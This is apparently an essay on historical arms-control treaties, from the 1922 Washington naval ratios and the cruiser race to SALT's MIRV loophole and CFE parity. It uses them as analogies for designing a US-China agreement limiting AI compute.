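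Japan asked for a fleet 70 percent as strong as the American one. In a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), the historian Sadao Asada traces the figure to a rule of thumb that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be at least one and a half times as strong as the defender. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as the Japanese at 10:7, and 1.67 times at 10:6. Japanese intelligence reported that American planners used the same rule, so each navy thought the difference between 60 and 70 percent could decide a war. American codebreakers were also reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and learned the lowest ratio Japan would accept.

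### Guam and the Philippines for ten percentage points

Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, led the Japanese delegation. He asked Hughes and Balfour how he could justify 60 percent to his own people, according to minutes quoted by Pell in *Memorandum of Conversation*, a later State Department record. He suggested it would help if the United States agreed not to strengthen its bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. Japan would then leave some of its own islands unfortified.

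Hughes answered that he could consider this only as part of a complete settlement. Article XIX of the treaty froze fortifications and naval bases on most American islands in the Pacific, including Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii. It also covered Hong Kong and several Japanese island groups, including Formosa and the Kuriles. Japan also kept Mutsu and gave up the older Settsu instead, which added fewer than 2,000 tons to its permitted fleet but made the fleet considerably more modern.

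In 1922, an American critic called the argument over 10:6 or 10:7 "a cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real victory (*A Naval View of the Washington Treaties*, Teaching American History). Without a strong base west of Hawaii, an American fleet would have had great difficulty fighting near Japan whatever the ratio. But the United States may have given up little by agreeing in Article XIX not to build one. When American officials discussed renewing the article in the 1930s, General Stanley Embick called the Philippines indefensible, and Admiral William Standley pointed out that the country had held them for 38 years without fortifying them.

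### The two Katōs

Katō Tomosaburō accepted the bargain because he expected Japan to lose a building race and thought that avoiding war with the United States was the essence of national defence. His chief naval adviser, Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji (no relation), saw American industrial power as a reason to oppose it. He argued that the United States could build so quickly once a war began that it needed fewer ships in peacetime than Japan did. He also believed that a sovereign state was entitled to parity, so he considered even 70 percent a concession. He cabled his dissent to Tokyo behind his chief's back, and on the day Japan accepted 60 percent, witnesses heard him shout that war with America "starts now".

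The navy minister overruled him but died in August 1923. By then Katō Kanji was vice-chief of the Naval General Staff, and a revised national defence policy treated the United States as the main hypothetical enemy and a clash as inevitable. The cuts after the treaty also spread the grievance to younger men. The naval academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the previous year's. Katō Kanji tried to make up for the ratio with risky night exercises. Four cruisers collided during one in August 1927, causing 120 casualties, and afterwards he told his commanders to train harder.

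By 1930 the quarrel was largely between the Navy Ministry and the Naval General Staff. The London treaty gave Japan 60 percent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers but about 70 percent across all smaller warships combined, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. Katō Kanji, now chief of the Naval General Staff, tried to appeal to the Emperor to block it. Fleet Admiral Tōgō Heihachirō, the navy's most revered figure, had approved the 60 percent ratio in 1921, but the National Diet Library's *Diagram of the various factions* places him among the opponents in 1930. Four years later Foreign Minister Hirota told the Diet he doubted it was rational to limit navies by ratio, according to *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*.

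The ratio probably didn't create this hostility, since Asada dates both the 70 percent doctrine and the idea of America as the hypothetical enemy to 1907. But it gave the treaty's opponents a single number that any officer could resent, while its benefit, the ships that America didn't build, was invisible.

### The freeze of 1972 and the senator who wanted equality

SALT I allowed the United States fewer launchers than the Soviet Union. It covered 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet land-based launchers and set separate limits for submarines. Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives a base of 656 submarine launch tubes for the United States, which could rise to 710, and 740 for the Soviet Union, which could rise to 950. Each side had to retire an older launcher for every tube it added above its base, so the combined totals stayed at 1,710 for the United States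 and about 2,350 for the Soviet Union.

The American government had reasons to accept this. The Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1* reports that the Soviet Union was deploying about 200 land-based missiles a year, while the United States had added no strategic missile launchers since 1967. At that rate, the Soviet lead would have grown by 1,000 launchers over the agreement's five-year term. The count also left out American advantages. *SALT Treaties* lists long-range bombers and nuclear weapons based within reach of the Soviet Union. The United States was also ahead in MIRVs, which the freeze did not limit.

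Many senators were unhappy with the totals anyway. Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, attached an amendment to the resolution approving the agreement. In it, Congress asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. SALT I was still approved, but the amendment made it very hard for any later president to agree to unequal limits again.

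Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok in November 1974 to equal limits of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers for each side, of which 1,320 could have multiple warheads. The Soviet Union stopped insisting that the total include American aircraft based in Europe. In March 1977, Jimmy Carter's administration proposed significant reductions, along with an alternative that postponed the arguments over the Backfire bomber and cruise missiles. Moscow rejected both as inconsistent with Vladivostok, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), and SALT II kept 2,400 as its starting ceiling.

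SALT II's equal ceilings required larger cuts from the Soviet Union than from the United States. At signing, the Soviet Union declared 2,504 launchers and bombers and the United States declared 2,283. To reach the treaty's later ceiling of 2,250, the Soviet Union would have had to remove 254 and the United States 33.

### Equal blocs, unequal cuts

The CFE Treaty's equal ceilings, such as 20,000 tanks for each group of states, required much larger cuts from the East. In 1988 NATO counted about 51,500 Warsaw Pact tanks in Europe and 16,400 of its own. The following January, the Pact published its own count of 59,500 for itself and 30,700 for NATO. On NATO's figures, a ceiling of 20,000 would have required the Pact to cut 31,500 tanks and NATO none. On the Pact's figures, the cuts would have been 39,500 for the Pact and 10,700 for NATO. Neither count used the treaty's later definitions, and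 Soviet withdrawals had changed the balance by the time of signing.

Gorbachev had already begun to cut his forces, and parity gave him a respectable way to cut them further. But the treaty set parity between two alliances, and one of them, the Warsaw Pact, dissolved in July 1991, before the treaty entered into force. Several of Moscow's former allies later joined NATO, and Russia had growing reason to complain that the agreed balance no longer matched the two sides.

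### Who gives up more

An equal ceiling most restricts whoever has more, while a freeze most restricts whoever is growing fastest. In 1972 the Soviet arsenal was growing fastest, but the freeze at least left the Soviet Union ahead. In 1921 the American and Japanese navies were both growing, and Japan had to stop while it was behind. The historian Thomas Buckley, also writing in Goldstein and Maurer, thinks the United States got a better ratio by restricting its rivals than it probably would have got by building.

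A party may resent having the lower ceiling even when the rest of the bargain favours it. Jackson objected to SALT I despite the American lead in bombers and warheads, and Katō Kanji objected to the Washington Treaty despite the fortification clause. The United States could seek a remedy more easily, because the Interim Agreement was to last only five years and negotiators were already working on its successor. Japan had to wait until 1930 to reopen the question, and then won only part of what it wanted. This is a reason to give an unequal ceiling a short term.

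### The gap between the United States and China

A freeze on compute today would leave China well behind. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that American sites had about 75 percent of the computing performance in their dataset and Chinese sites about 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. The dataset covers only a fraction of the world's AI chips, so the ratio is rough. American Compass's *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook*, which argues for banning all sales of advanced AI chips to China, puts Chinese chips at least one generation behind. The gap in models is narrower, with the best Chinese models some months behind the best American ones.

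Some Americans conclude that they don't need a treaty yet. In *America First*, mtslive says only one country can produce a frontier model and asks whether the United States could slow down alone. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect a slowdown to let China win have misread China's capabilities. His title refers to the American fear, around 1960, of a Soviet missile lead that didn't exist. If he is right, the United States has time to negotiate, but it would also give up more by accepting equal ceilings because its lead is large.

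*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not agree to a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place. Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be prepared to threaten "throttling", or holding back China's AI progress, to encourage a mutual deal. An earlier essay in Lawfare explains that second place could be frightening because a rival whose AI gave it unassailable military dominance could annihilate the loser in a war.

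Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, expect China to refuse real limits on its nuclear forces until they match those of the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* notes that Chinese leaders have had no experience like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which preceded the first substantive US-Soviet agreements. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country. In 1921, Katō Kanji said much the same about the Anglo-American position.

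Japan did accept an inferior ratio, though, and kept to the treaty system for more than a decade. Maurer and Maurer attribute this partly to fear of what the United States could build, which supports the idea that the threat of a buildup can help secure unequal limits. They also note that China has far greater economic and technological power than Imperial Japan had, so the same threat may frighten China less.

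### Three rules for two countries

Suppose country E has 10 million H100-equivalents and plans to have 20 million in two years, while country F has 2 million and plans to have 5 million. Chip figures in the table are in millions.

| Rule | E removes now | F removes now | E in two years | F in two years | F as a share of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Same cap on every training run | 0 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 25% |
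| Proportional freeze at present totals | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Equal total of 10 million | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Equal total of 5 million | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 100% |

The cap on each run is the same for both countries, but it doesn't limit how many runs each can complete. If the cap is 10^24 FLOP, which takes about 400 H100s running for a month, E could complete 50,000 such runs a month by the end and F only 12,500. E would also keep any better models it had trained before the agreement, so an equal rule like the one Scher and colleagues drafted could preserve an American lead.

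The freeze leaves F with a 20 percent share instead of the 25 percent it could otherwise expect, but it also shrinks the gap from 15 million chips to 8 million. Katō Tomosaburō would probably have focused on the smaller gap and Katō Kanji on the smaller share. An equal total comes closest to meeting Goldstein and Salib's condition, but it requires E either to destroy half its chips under the lower ceiling or to stop adding chips under the higher one while F catches up.

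If E could threaten to hold F to 3 million chips without an agreement, or 15 percent of E's total, a freeze at 20 percent would look better to F. F would still be signing under pressure, as many Japanese officers felt their country had done.

The United States could also offer China a concession outside the ceiling, as it did for Japan with the fortification clause, which left Guam unfortified. The obvious one is to relax American controls on chip-making equipment. But that would help China make more of the chips the freeze was meant to limit, whereas the fortification clause added no tonnage to Japan's fleet.

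## Foreseeing growth outside the ceiling: cruisers after 1922

The Washington Treaty capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships and aircraft carriers, but not of cruisers, the fast, lightly protected ships that scouted for the battle fleet and hunted or guarded merchant shipping. The text in Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States limits each cruiser only to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, so a navy could build as many as it could afford.

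The negotiators knew they were leaving this gap. Hughes's opening plan would have limited smaller warships in proportion to battleships, as The Spectator (1921) reported that week. But France refused to accept less than 330,000 tons of smaller surface ships and 90,000 tons of submarines. Britain wanted about 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would agree to. According to Naval Gazing, the dispute became so heated that the delegates gave up on setting totals.

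### Why every cruiser weighed 10,000 tons

The treaty still had to limit each ship, because otherwise a navy could have built a small battleship and called it a cruiser. Naval Gazing traces the limits to Britain's Hawkins class, wartime ships of just under 10,000 tons with 7.5-inch guns, which Britain wanted to keep.

Other navies were already moving towards the same size. The forum thread *AHC/WI* quotes a passage on this from the naval historian Norman Friedman's *British Cruisers*. In 1920 the US Navy's General Board recommended thirty 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns, and an American admiral explained that smaller ships would lack the range they needed in the Pacific. The British officer Frederic Dreyer feared an upward spiral that would leave Britain unable to afford enough cruisers, and regretted that the Hawkins class had started it. His colleagues still asked about a 15,000-ton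 ship with 10-inch guns. The designers estimated that it would need about 19,000 tons, but the treaty stopped the growth at 10,000.

The limit also removed most of the reasons to build anything smaller. A larger cruiser cost more money but used up no treaty allowance, and a smaller one risked meeting an enemy it could neither fight nor outrun. Earl Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet at Jutland, complained in 1927 that the limit had made nearly every British cruiser obsolete at once (*New Cruisers*, a newspaper report). According to the 1931 U.S. Naval Institute article, navies wanted these cruisers because they were "the biggest and most powerful ships allowed in their class" and because other navies had them.

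A compute cap on each training run, with no cap on the number of runs, has the same form as the cruiser clause. If the cap works, many developers will probably train up to the limit.

### Seventy cruisers at Geneva

In 1927 President Coolidge invited the other powers to Geneva to extend the Washington ratio to smaller ships. France and Italy declined, so only the United States, Britain and Japan negotiated. *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)* (Szudarek, 2014) follows the talks through the British cabinet papers.

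The Admiralty calculated that each navy needed five cruisers with the fleet for every three capital ships, plus more to protect trade, depending on the length of its country's sea routes and the traffic on them. The Americans proposed equal tonnage for themselves and Britain, and three-fifths of that for Japan.

| | Cruisers needed, by the British method | American opening offer (tons) |
|---|---|---|
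| British Empire | 25 for the fleet + 45 for trade = 70 | 250,000–300,000 |
| United States | 25 + 22 = 47 | 250,000–300,000 |
| Japan | 15 + 6 = 21 | 150,000–180,000 |

Britain's 70 cruisers would have totaled about 600,000 tons, compared with the roughly 380,000 tons it had built or under construction. The Americans were dismayed. They raised their offer to 400,000 tons each, but wanted 25 of their own cruisers to be 10,000-ton ships and wanted 8-inch guns on all their cruisers. The Admiralty calculated that 400,000 tons would give Britain only 47 cruisers, 12 of 10,000 tons and 35 of 8,000. To keep 70 cruisers within that limit, Britain would have had to build ships averaging 5,700 tons, which the American ships would have outgunned.

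Each side had a sound reason for the ships it wanted. Britain could use smaller cruisers because it had fuelling bases along the main trade routes. The United States lacked such bases, so the Naval Institute's writer thought it needed a ship of at least 9,000 tons to do what a 6,500-ton ship could do for Britain. Equal tonnage would therefore give Britain fewer ships than it thought it needed, and a low limit on size would leave American ships with too little range.

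The British cabinet was willing to say that the United States could build as many cruisers as it liked, but many ministers did not want to write equality in small cruisers into a treaty. They also worried that if the United States built 70 cruisers, Japan would ask for 50, and the Admiralty would then need more than 70. Austen Chamberlain, now foreign secretary, called this a vicious circle.

British and Japanese delegates agreed in July on a compromise that would have allowed Britain 500,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and Japan 325,000. Britain and the United States would each have had 12 of the largest cruisers, and Japan eight. Ministers in London objected to it, the Americans would not give up 8-inch guns on smaller cruisers, and the conference broke up on 4 August. Poor preparation had made agreement harder. The Admiralty had kept its plan secret to surprise the Americans, and Chamberlain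 later admitted that going in without preliminary talks was a great mistake.

In February 1927 Ronald Campbell, a Foreign Office official, predicted that in Washington, "if no agreement is reached, the case for building is unassailable". Two years later Congress authorised fifteen more heavy cruisers. Britain, by contrast, cut its 1927 programme from three cruisers to one.

### The ceilings of 1930

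The London treaty used an idea from the British plan at Geneva and divided cruisers by gun size. Heavy cruisers had guns above 6.1 inches, and light cruisers had smaller ones.

| | Heavy cruisers | Heavy cruiser tons | Light cruiser tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 180,000 | 143,500 |
| Britain | 15 | 146,800 | 192,200 |
| Japan | 12 | 108,400 | 100,450 |

The Americans got more heavy cruisers and the British more tonnage overall, so neither had to accept the other's idea of a cruiser. Britain also lowered its demand from 70 cruisers to 50. Fanning (1995) argues in *Peace and Disarmament* that the failure at Geneva helped prepare this agreement. Hoover and MacDonald avoided one of the mistakes made at Geneva by negotiating with each other before the conference met.

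For Britain and Japan, the heavy cruiser ceilings matched the modern ships they had already built or laid down, so the treaty stopped further growth but reversed little of what had happened since 1922. An exception was the Hawkins class, the four British ships on which the treaty system's first cruiser limit was based, which were now due to be retired under that system. The navy minister told Parliament that Britain could replace all four between 1934 and 1936 (Hansard, 1930).

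British enthusiasm for heavy cruisers had faded by March 1931, when the Daily Telegraph reported that the navy would build no more, and called them "a hybrid type, born of political expediency" (*Hybrid Cruisers*).

### Fifteen smaller guns

Japan had used up its heavy cruiser allowance, but it could still build light cruisers of up to 10,000 tons as long as their total stayed within the ceiling. In 1931 it laid down the first of four Mogami-class cruisers, which it declared at 8,500 tons. Each carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest the light category allowed. The designers left enough room in the mountings for 8-inch turrets, and the navy fitted ten 8-inch guns to each ship in 1939 and 1940. Japan had left the treaties by then, so the new guns broke no agreement in force. But the declared tonnage was false. The ships ended up above 11,000 tons, and Naval Gazing considers the class probably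 the worst violator of the tonnage limit.

The Naval Institute's writer had foreseen this kind of ship in 1931. He calculated that a 6-inch gun could fire two to three times as fast as an 8-inch gun, so a fast cruiser with nine to twelve 6-inch guns could overwhelm a heavy cruiser once it got close enough for its shells to penetrate. A cruiser with fifteen 6-inch guns could fire three to five times as many shells a minute as one with nine or ten 8-inch guns.

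The United States answered with nine large light cruisers of the Brooklyn type, each with fifteen 6-inch guns. Britain built ten of the Southampton type, each with twelve. The British ships weighed over 9,000 tons each, though Britain would have preferred smaller ones. Its light cruiser ceiling had room for 37 ships of 5,200 tons but only 21 of 9,100. Under this total ceiling, unlike under the Washington clause, building larger ships meant having fewer, but Britain still built large ones because Japan had. Developers could similarly shift compute to reinforcement learning if a cap covered only a model's initial training.

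In 1936, after Japan had walked out of the talks, the remaining powers agreed to limit cruisers to 8,000 tons and 6-inch guns. This was close to the 7,500-ton limit Britain had sought earlier at Geneva. United Press Association's *Smaller Cruisers* put the expected saving at £300,000 for each new British ship.

The London treaty also exempted warships under 600 tons, and several navies built torpedo boats to fit the exemption. Japan loaded so many weapons onto its Chidori-class boats that one, the Tomozuru, capsized in 1934.

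### How much tonnage moved into cruisers

A rough measure of the leakage is the heavy cruiser tonnage each navy laid down from 1922 to 1930, divided by the capital-ship tonnage it gave up under the Washington Treaty. The cruiser figures are declared weights, with every American ship counted at 10,000 tons.

| | Heavy cruisers laid down | Tons | Capital ships given up (tons) | Cruisers as a share |
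|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Australia | 15 | 146,800 | 591,000 | 25% |
| United States | 11 | 110,000 | 771,000 | 14% |
| Japan | 12 | 108,400 | 415,000 | 26% |
| Total | 38 | 365,200 | 1,777,000 | 21% |

By this measure, the three navies replaced about a fifth of the tonnage with heavy cruisers. Adding the light cruisers they laid down in the same years, about 25,000 tons, raises the share to 22 percent. France and Italy each laid down six heavy cruisers by the end of 1930 and a seventh in March 1931. They don't belong in the calculation, because the treaty made them give up little. They could also have laid down new battleships in 1927 and 1929 under the treaty but chose not to, so the capital-ship ceiling can't have caused them to build cruisers instead.

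The result depends heavily on which capital ships count as a loss. Many of those the three navies scrapped were old and would have been retired soon anyway. If only the unfinished ships count, the share becomes 37 percent. Those ships came to about 980,000 tons by Hughes's figures, after subtracting the three that the treaty spared. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* puts the scrapping by all five powers at over 1.6 million tons, somewhat less than the three-power total in the table. Dividing the tonnage of all fifty heavy cruisers by that figure gives 30 percent.

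A larger problem is that navies would have built some cruisers without a treaty. The United States' 1920 plan would have given it 300,000 tons of heavy cruisers, nearly three times what it laid down by 1930. Measured against that plan, the treaty did not shift any American building into cruisers. But the plan is a poor guide to what the country would have built, because Congress refused to fund even five cruisers in 1921.

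Declared weights also understate the growth outside the ceiling, since several Japanese and Italian cruisers were heavier than declared. If Japan's eight largest heavy cruisers were each 15 percent over their declared weight, that would add 12,000 tons and raise Japan's share by about three percentage points.

The calculation also leaves out carriers and submarines. The United States converted condemned capital ships into the carriers Lexington and Saratoga, and Japan converted others into Akagi and Kaga. These ships counted towards the carrier ceilings, so the conversions were an authorised change of use. The two American ships took up 66,000 of the 135,000 tons allowed, even at their understated weight. Submarines had no ceiling until 1930, when the London treaty limited Britain, the United States and Japan to 52,700 tons each. That was well below the 90,000 tons Hughes had proposed for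 Britain and the United States in 1921.

### A new race or a cheaper one

The Naval Institute's writer blamed the treaty for the cruiser race. He thought its framers did not realize they were forcing a new type of ship on every navy and raising "naval expenditure all along the line". Other navies would need faster destroyers, better-armed carriers and eventually small battlecruisers to deal with the new ships.

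He was right that the limit made the type uniform and older ships obsolete sooner. His claim about total spending is much weaker, because he compared cruisers before and after the treaty and left out the battleships that nobody was building. A British heavy cruiser cost about £2 million and the battleship Nelson about £7.5 million, which is roughly the same per ton. Britain's fifteen heavy cruisers cost around £30 million over most of a decade. The capital ships the Admiralty had wanted in 1921 would have cost an estimated £75 million, and they would have needed cruisers too.

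The number of cruisers had also fallen. According to Archibald Hurd, a naval journalist quoted in *New Cruisers*, Britain had 110 cruisers before the First World War and another 17 under construction. In February 1927 it had 48 and was building 14, according to Szudarek. The older total includes many small and outdated ships, but it is hard to see a general cruiser boom in these figures.

The case against the treaty is strongest in the United States. Congress rejected cruisers in 1921, when no treaty encouraged them, and authorised fifteen in 1929, after the failed Geneva conference had made cruiser parity a matter of national pride. But Andrade's *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937* finds that the navy adjusted to the treaties far more easily than to congressional neglect. Overall, the treaty seems to have replaced an expensive race with a cheaper one, though the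 Geneva conference probably made that race worse for a few years.

### Did the pause store up a surge?

People who oppose a pause in AI development sometimes argue that it would only postpone progress, because chips and methods would keep improving during the pause and the first models after it would be a sudden jump. Some cite the US Navy as a precedent. It entered the Second World War with seven fleet carriers and added more than twenty large and light carriers by 1945, and its aircraft were far better than those it had flown in the 1920s.

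An obvious objection is that the United States would have built a huge fleet for the war with Japan whether or not it had signed a treaty in 1922. Figures for total naval tonnage don't resolve this, because some of the available series mix warships with supply ships and contain large errors.

Battleships are a better test because they were the ships whose construction the treaties paused. The United States laid down ten between 1937 and its entry into the war in December 1941. A fleet of 15 battleships with a service life of 20 years needs three replacements every four years, so the fifteen-year holiday had created a backlog of about eleven. This suggests that the pause concentrated construction that would otherwise have been spread out. Tension with Germany and Japan must also account for some of the construction, so the backlog may explain less of it than the similarity between the two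 figures implies.

In Britain the holiday had nearly the opposite effect. Naval Gazing says it did terrible damage to the private firms that built battleships. Admiral David Beatty had argued in 1921 for slow, continuous construction instead, partly because yards and armour works can't survive for long without orders. Under a cap that limited only training, chip factories would still have orders, because they could keep selling to companies that serve existing models. Developers would then have much more computing capacity when the cap ended than when it began.

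## Limiting improvement directly: multiple warheads and new types

SALT I froze the number of launchers but barely limited the missiles inside them. According to a 1973 NATO briefing, the agreement put no significant limits on missile quality apart from silo size, and none at all on bombers or cruise missiles. The United States was already fitting several warheads to each missile, and the Soviet Union soon did the same.

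### How a MIRV works

The booster rockets of a MIRVed missile burn out within minutes and fall away, leaving a small vehicle called a bus that carries a computer, small engines and several re-entry vehicles. The bus steers onto a path towards the first target and releases a re-entry vehicle, then changes its speed or direction and releases the next. Earlier missiles with several warheads could only scatter them around one target.

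President Johnson approved the American programme in 1965 as a hedge against Soviet missile defences, which would run out of interceptors sooner if each missile carried several warheads. The programme also added warheads cheaply, because it required no new silos.

The drawback is that when both sides have MIRVs, each government would have a reason to fire first in a crisis. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would use up its whole force on 500 silos. With three, it could cover all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. American officials made a similar calculation in June 1969. If the Soviet Union put eight warheads on each of 400 SS-9 missiles, it could aim 3,200 warheads at the 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

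### The chance to stop in 1969

Gerard Smith, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the SALT delegation, proposed in 1969 that both countries stop where they were, with no more launchers, no MIRVs and no missile defences. He warned that a treaty that left some weapons out would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

His plan depended on banning flight tests before either side had finished them. Radars and satellites could detect the tests, so the ban would need no inspectors. But once a country had a working MIRV, outsiders could not tell which of its missiles carried one. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven MIRV tests on Minuteman missiles and planned 21 more over the next year. It completed the tests in the summer of 1970.

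Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, uses declassified records to show that President Nixon wanted to keep MIRVs and refused to let Smith propose a ban in 1969. But the Senate voted 72 to 6 for suspending deployments, so in April 1970 the White House made an offer that it expected Moscow to reject. The offer would have banned testing and deployment but not production, with on-site inspection. The Soviet Union proposed banning production and deployment but not testing, with no inspection. The American proposal would have stopped Soviet tests before they began, while the Soviet one would have let Moscow catch up in testing. Arms Control Wonk (2009) adds that Washington also wanted inspections of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and the dismantling of early-warning radars.

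Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later gave his reasons in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*. He said that MIRVs were the only funded programme that could answer the Soviet build-up, that the administration doubted Soviet warheads would become accurate enough to threaten American silos, and that Moscow ignored hints to raise the subject. The last reason fits poorly with Kieninger's evidence that Nixon forbade his delegation to explore Soviet views on MIRVs. The need for inspection is also a weak explanation, because a presidential advisory committee told Nixon that the United States could monitor a flight-test ban without it. Arms Control Wonk (2016) concludes that the administration mainly wanted freedom of action. Even so, nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's plan, which would have left the Americans with test experience that the Soviet Union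 lacked.

In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that SALT I had "confined the competition with the Soviet Union to the area of technology", where the United States had the advantage. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs a year later. By then Kissinger was trying to stop the Soviets from putting MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept its own. He privately called this position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward", and Brezhnev rejected it.

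### Similar launchers, three times the warheads

The table gives estimates for the end of each year. Launchers include bombers, and warheads include bombs.

| | US launchers | US warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2,100 | 5,239 | 1,985 | 2,216 |
| 1972 | 2,167 | 7,873 | 2,247 | 2,573 |
| 1980 | 2,022 | 10,608 | 2,545 | 7,480 |
| 1989 | 1,903 | 12,477 | 2,467 | 11,320 |

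From 1970 to 1989, the two countries' total launchers increased by 7 percent, while their warheads more than tripled. The United States had 656 submarine launch tubes in both 1970 and 1978, but the number of warheads in them rose from 656 to 5,120. Soviet land-based launchers fell from 1,587 in 1974 to 1,356 in 1989, while their warheads rose from 1,587 to 6,450.

These figures are approximate. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, put the Soviet total at 11,252 at the end of 1990. They assume that Soviet missiles carried either as many warheads as they could or the number in the SALT or START rules, and think the true number was probably lower. The Pentagon's public estimates for January 1980 were lower for both countries, at 9,200 American and 6,000 Soviet warheads.

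The number of Soviet warheads still grew more slowly than some Americans had feared. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, cites intelligence projections of as many as 14,000 warheads on Soviet land-based missiles by the mid-1980s. The actual number in 1985 was about 6,400.

The freeze did not cause the American MIRV programme, which was already seven years old in 1972. It may have diverted more effort into MIRVs on the Soviet side, where it stopped a rapid build-up of silos, but the CIA had seen signs of a Soviet MIRV programme as early as 1969. SALT I seems mostly to have left the competition in MIRVs, the main one, unrestricted rather than to have shifted effort into it.

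Accuracy also improved, which counting launchers or warheads would not reveal. In the early 1970s American warheads could land within a quarter of a mile of the target and Soviet ones within about half a mile, according to Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*. The distance at which a blast can crush a silo grows with the cube root of the explosive yield, so halving the miss distance raises the chance of destroying the silo about as much as multiplying the yield by eight.

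Cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft, became one of the two main disagreements in the SALT II talks in 1975, according to the Aerospace Corporation. A protocol to SALT II would have banned deploying long-range cruise missiles on land or at sea, but only until the end of 1981, and it never took effect. Norris and Cochran estimate that the United States had 1,600 air-launched cruise missiles on its bombers by the end of 1989.

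### Was competition in quality safer?

The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in *Arms Races* (1958) that competition in the quality of weapons was less dangerous than competition in quantity. In a quantitative race, he thought, two states build more and more of the same weapons. The cost grows every year, so governments stir up fear of the enemy to justify it. The state with more resources eventually gains a permanent lead, and its rival may choose to fight before that happens.

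He compared a qualitative race to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a new starting line. Because rivals tend to make the same discoveries at about the same time, neither keeps its lead for long. The Soviet Union, for example, tested a hydrogen weapon ten months after the United States. New weapons also replace old ones, so total spending need not rise. British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867, as ironclads replaced wooden battleships.

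MIRVs fit the part of his theory about equality. The United States had about three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1972 but only 10 percent more in 1989. MIRVs fit the part about safety less well. As the two sides became more equal, each also gained more from striking first, so the danger of an innovation depends on what it does as well as on who has it.

Huntington also thought a leading power should introduce an innovation first if its rivals were about to introduce it. He praised Britain for building the battleship Dreadnought in 1905–06, although it made the rest of the British fleet obsolete. Nixon could have defended MIRVs in the same way. But a test ban might have kept the United States and the Soviet Union from finishing a reliable MIRV, and the British Admiralty had no such option with Dreadnought.

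When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987, its editors calculated that the five arms races on Huntington's list that ended in war had lasted about 5 years on average, compared with 20 years for the five that petered out. They took this as some support for his view that long races are safer. The support is weak, because the short races ended when war broke out.

### Limits on each ship

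The Washington Treaty limited the quality of ships as well as their total tonnage, and it capped battleship guns at 16 inches. Britain had been designing battleships with 18-inch guns before the conference, but no party put guns above the limit on a new battleship while the treaty was in force. Gun calibre can be hidden, however. After Japan had left the treaties, it gave the battleship Yamato 18.1-inch guns, and American intelligence believed for much of the Second World War that they were 16-inch.

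The treaty limited each ship's weight, so designers made ships better within the limit by saving weight. On HMS Nelson, they put all three main turrets in front of the bridge so that a shorter stretch of armour could protect them.

Navies could also improve the battleships they already had. The treaty allowed up to 3,000 tons of extra protection per ship against aircraft and submarines, but generally barred changes to the side armour or to the calibre, number or mounting of the main guns. When American officials considered raising the angle of their guns to give them more range, Britain objected that this would break the rule. The treaty didn't restrict engines, and in the 1930s Japan rebuilt its old Kongō-class battlecruisers to reach about 30 knots.

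The 20-year minimum age for replacing a capital ship was easier to check, because other powers could see when a yard laid a new keel. The rule slowed each new generation of ships without anyone having to judge how good they were. A compute agreement could copy it by setting a minimum time between a developer's largest training runs, though improvements to existing models would then matter more, as improvements to old battleships did.

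The 1936 London treaty relied entirely on such limits. It capped the size and guns of each ship and required the parties to exchange details of new ships months before laying them down. It also barred new warships between 8,000 and 17,500 tons, the gap between cruisers and capital ships, to prevent an intermediate type. With no limit on numbers, a navy could build as many permitted ships as it could pay for, much as SALT I let each side put as many warheads as it liked on a fixed number of missiles. The treaty is a poor test of whether purely qualitative limits last, because Japan never joined it and laid down Yamato, nearly twice the permitted size, in 1937, and war began two years later.

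### SALT II's one new missile

In SALT II the two governments promised to limit their weapons "quantitatively and qualitatively" and to show restraint in developing new types, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *SALT II Treaty*. Another article allowed modernisation, subject to the rest of the treaty. Neither provision contained anything a monitor could measure, so the real limits were in the detailed rules.

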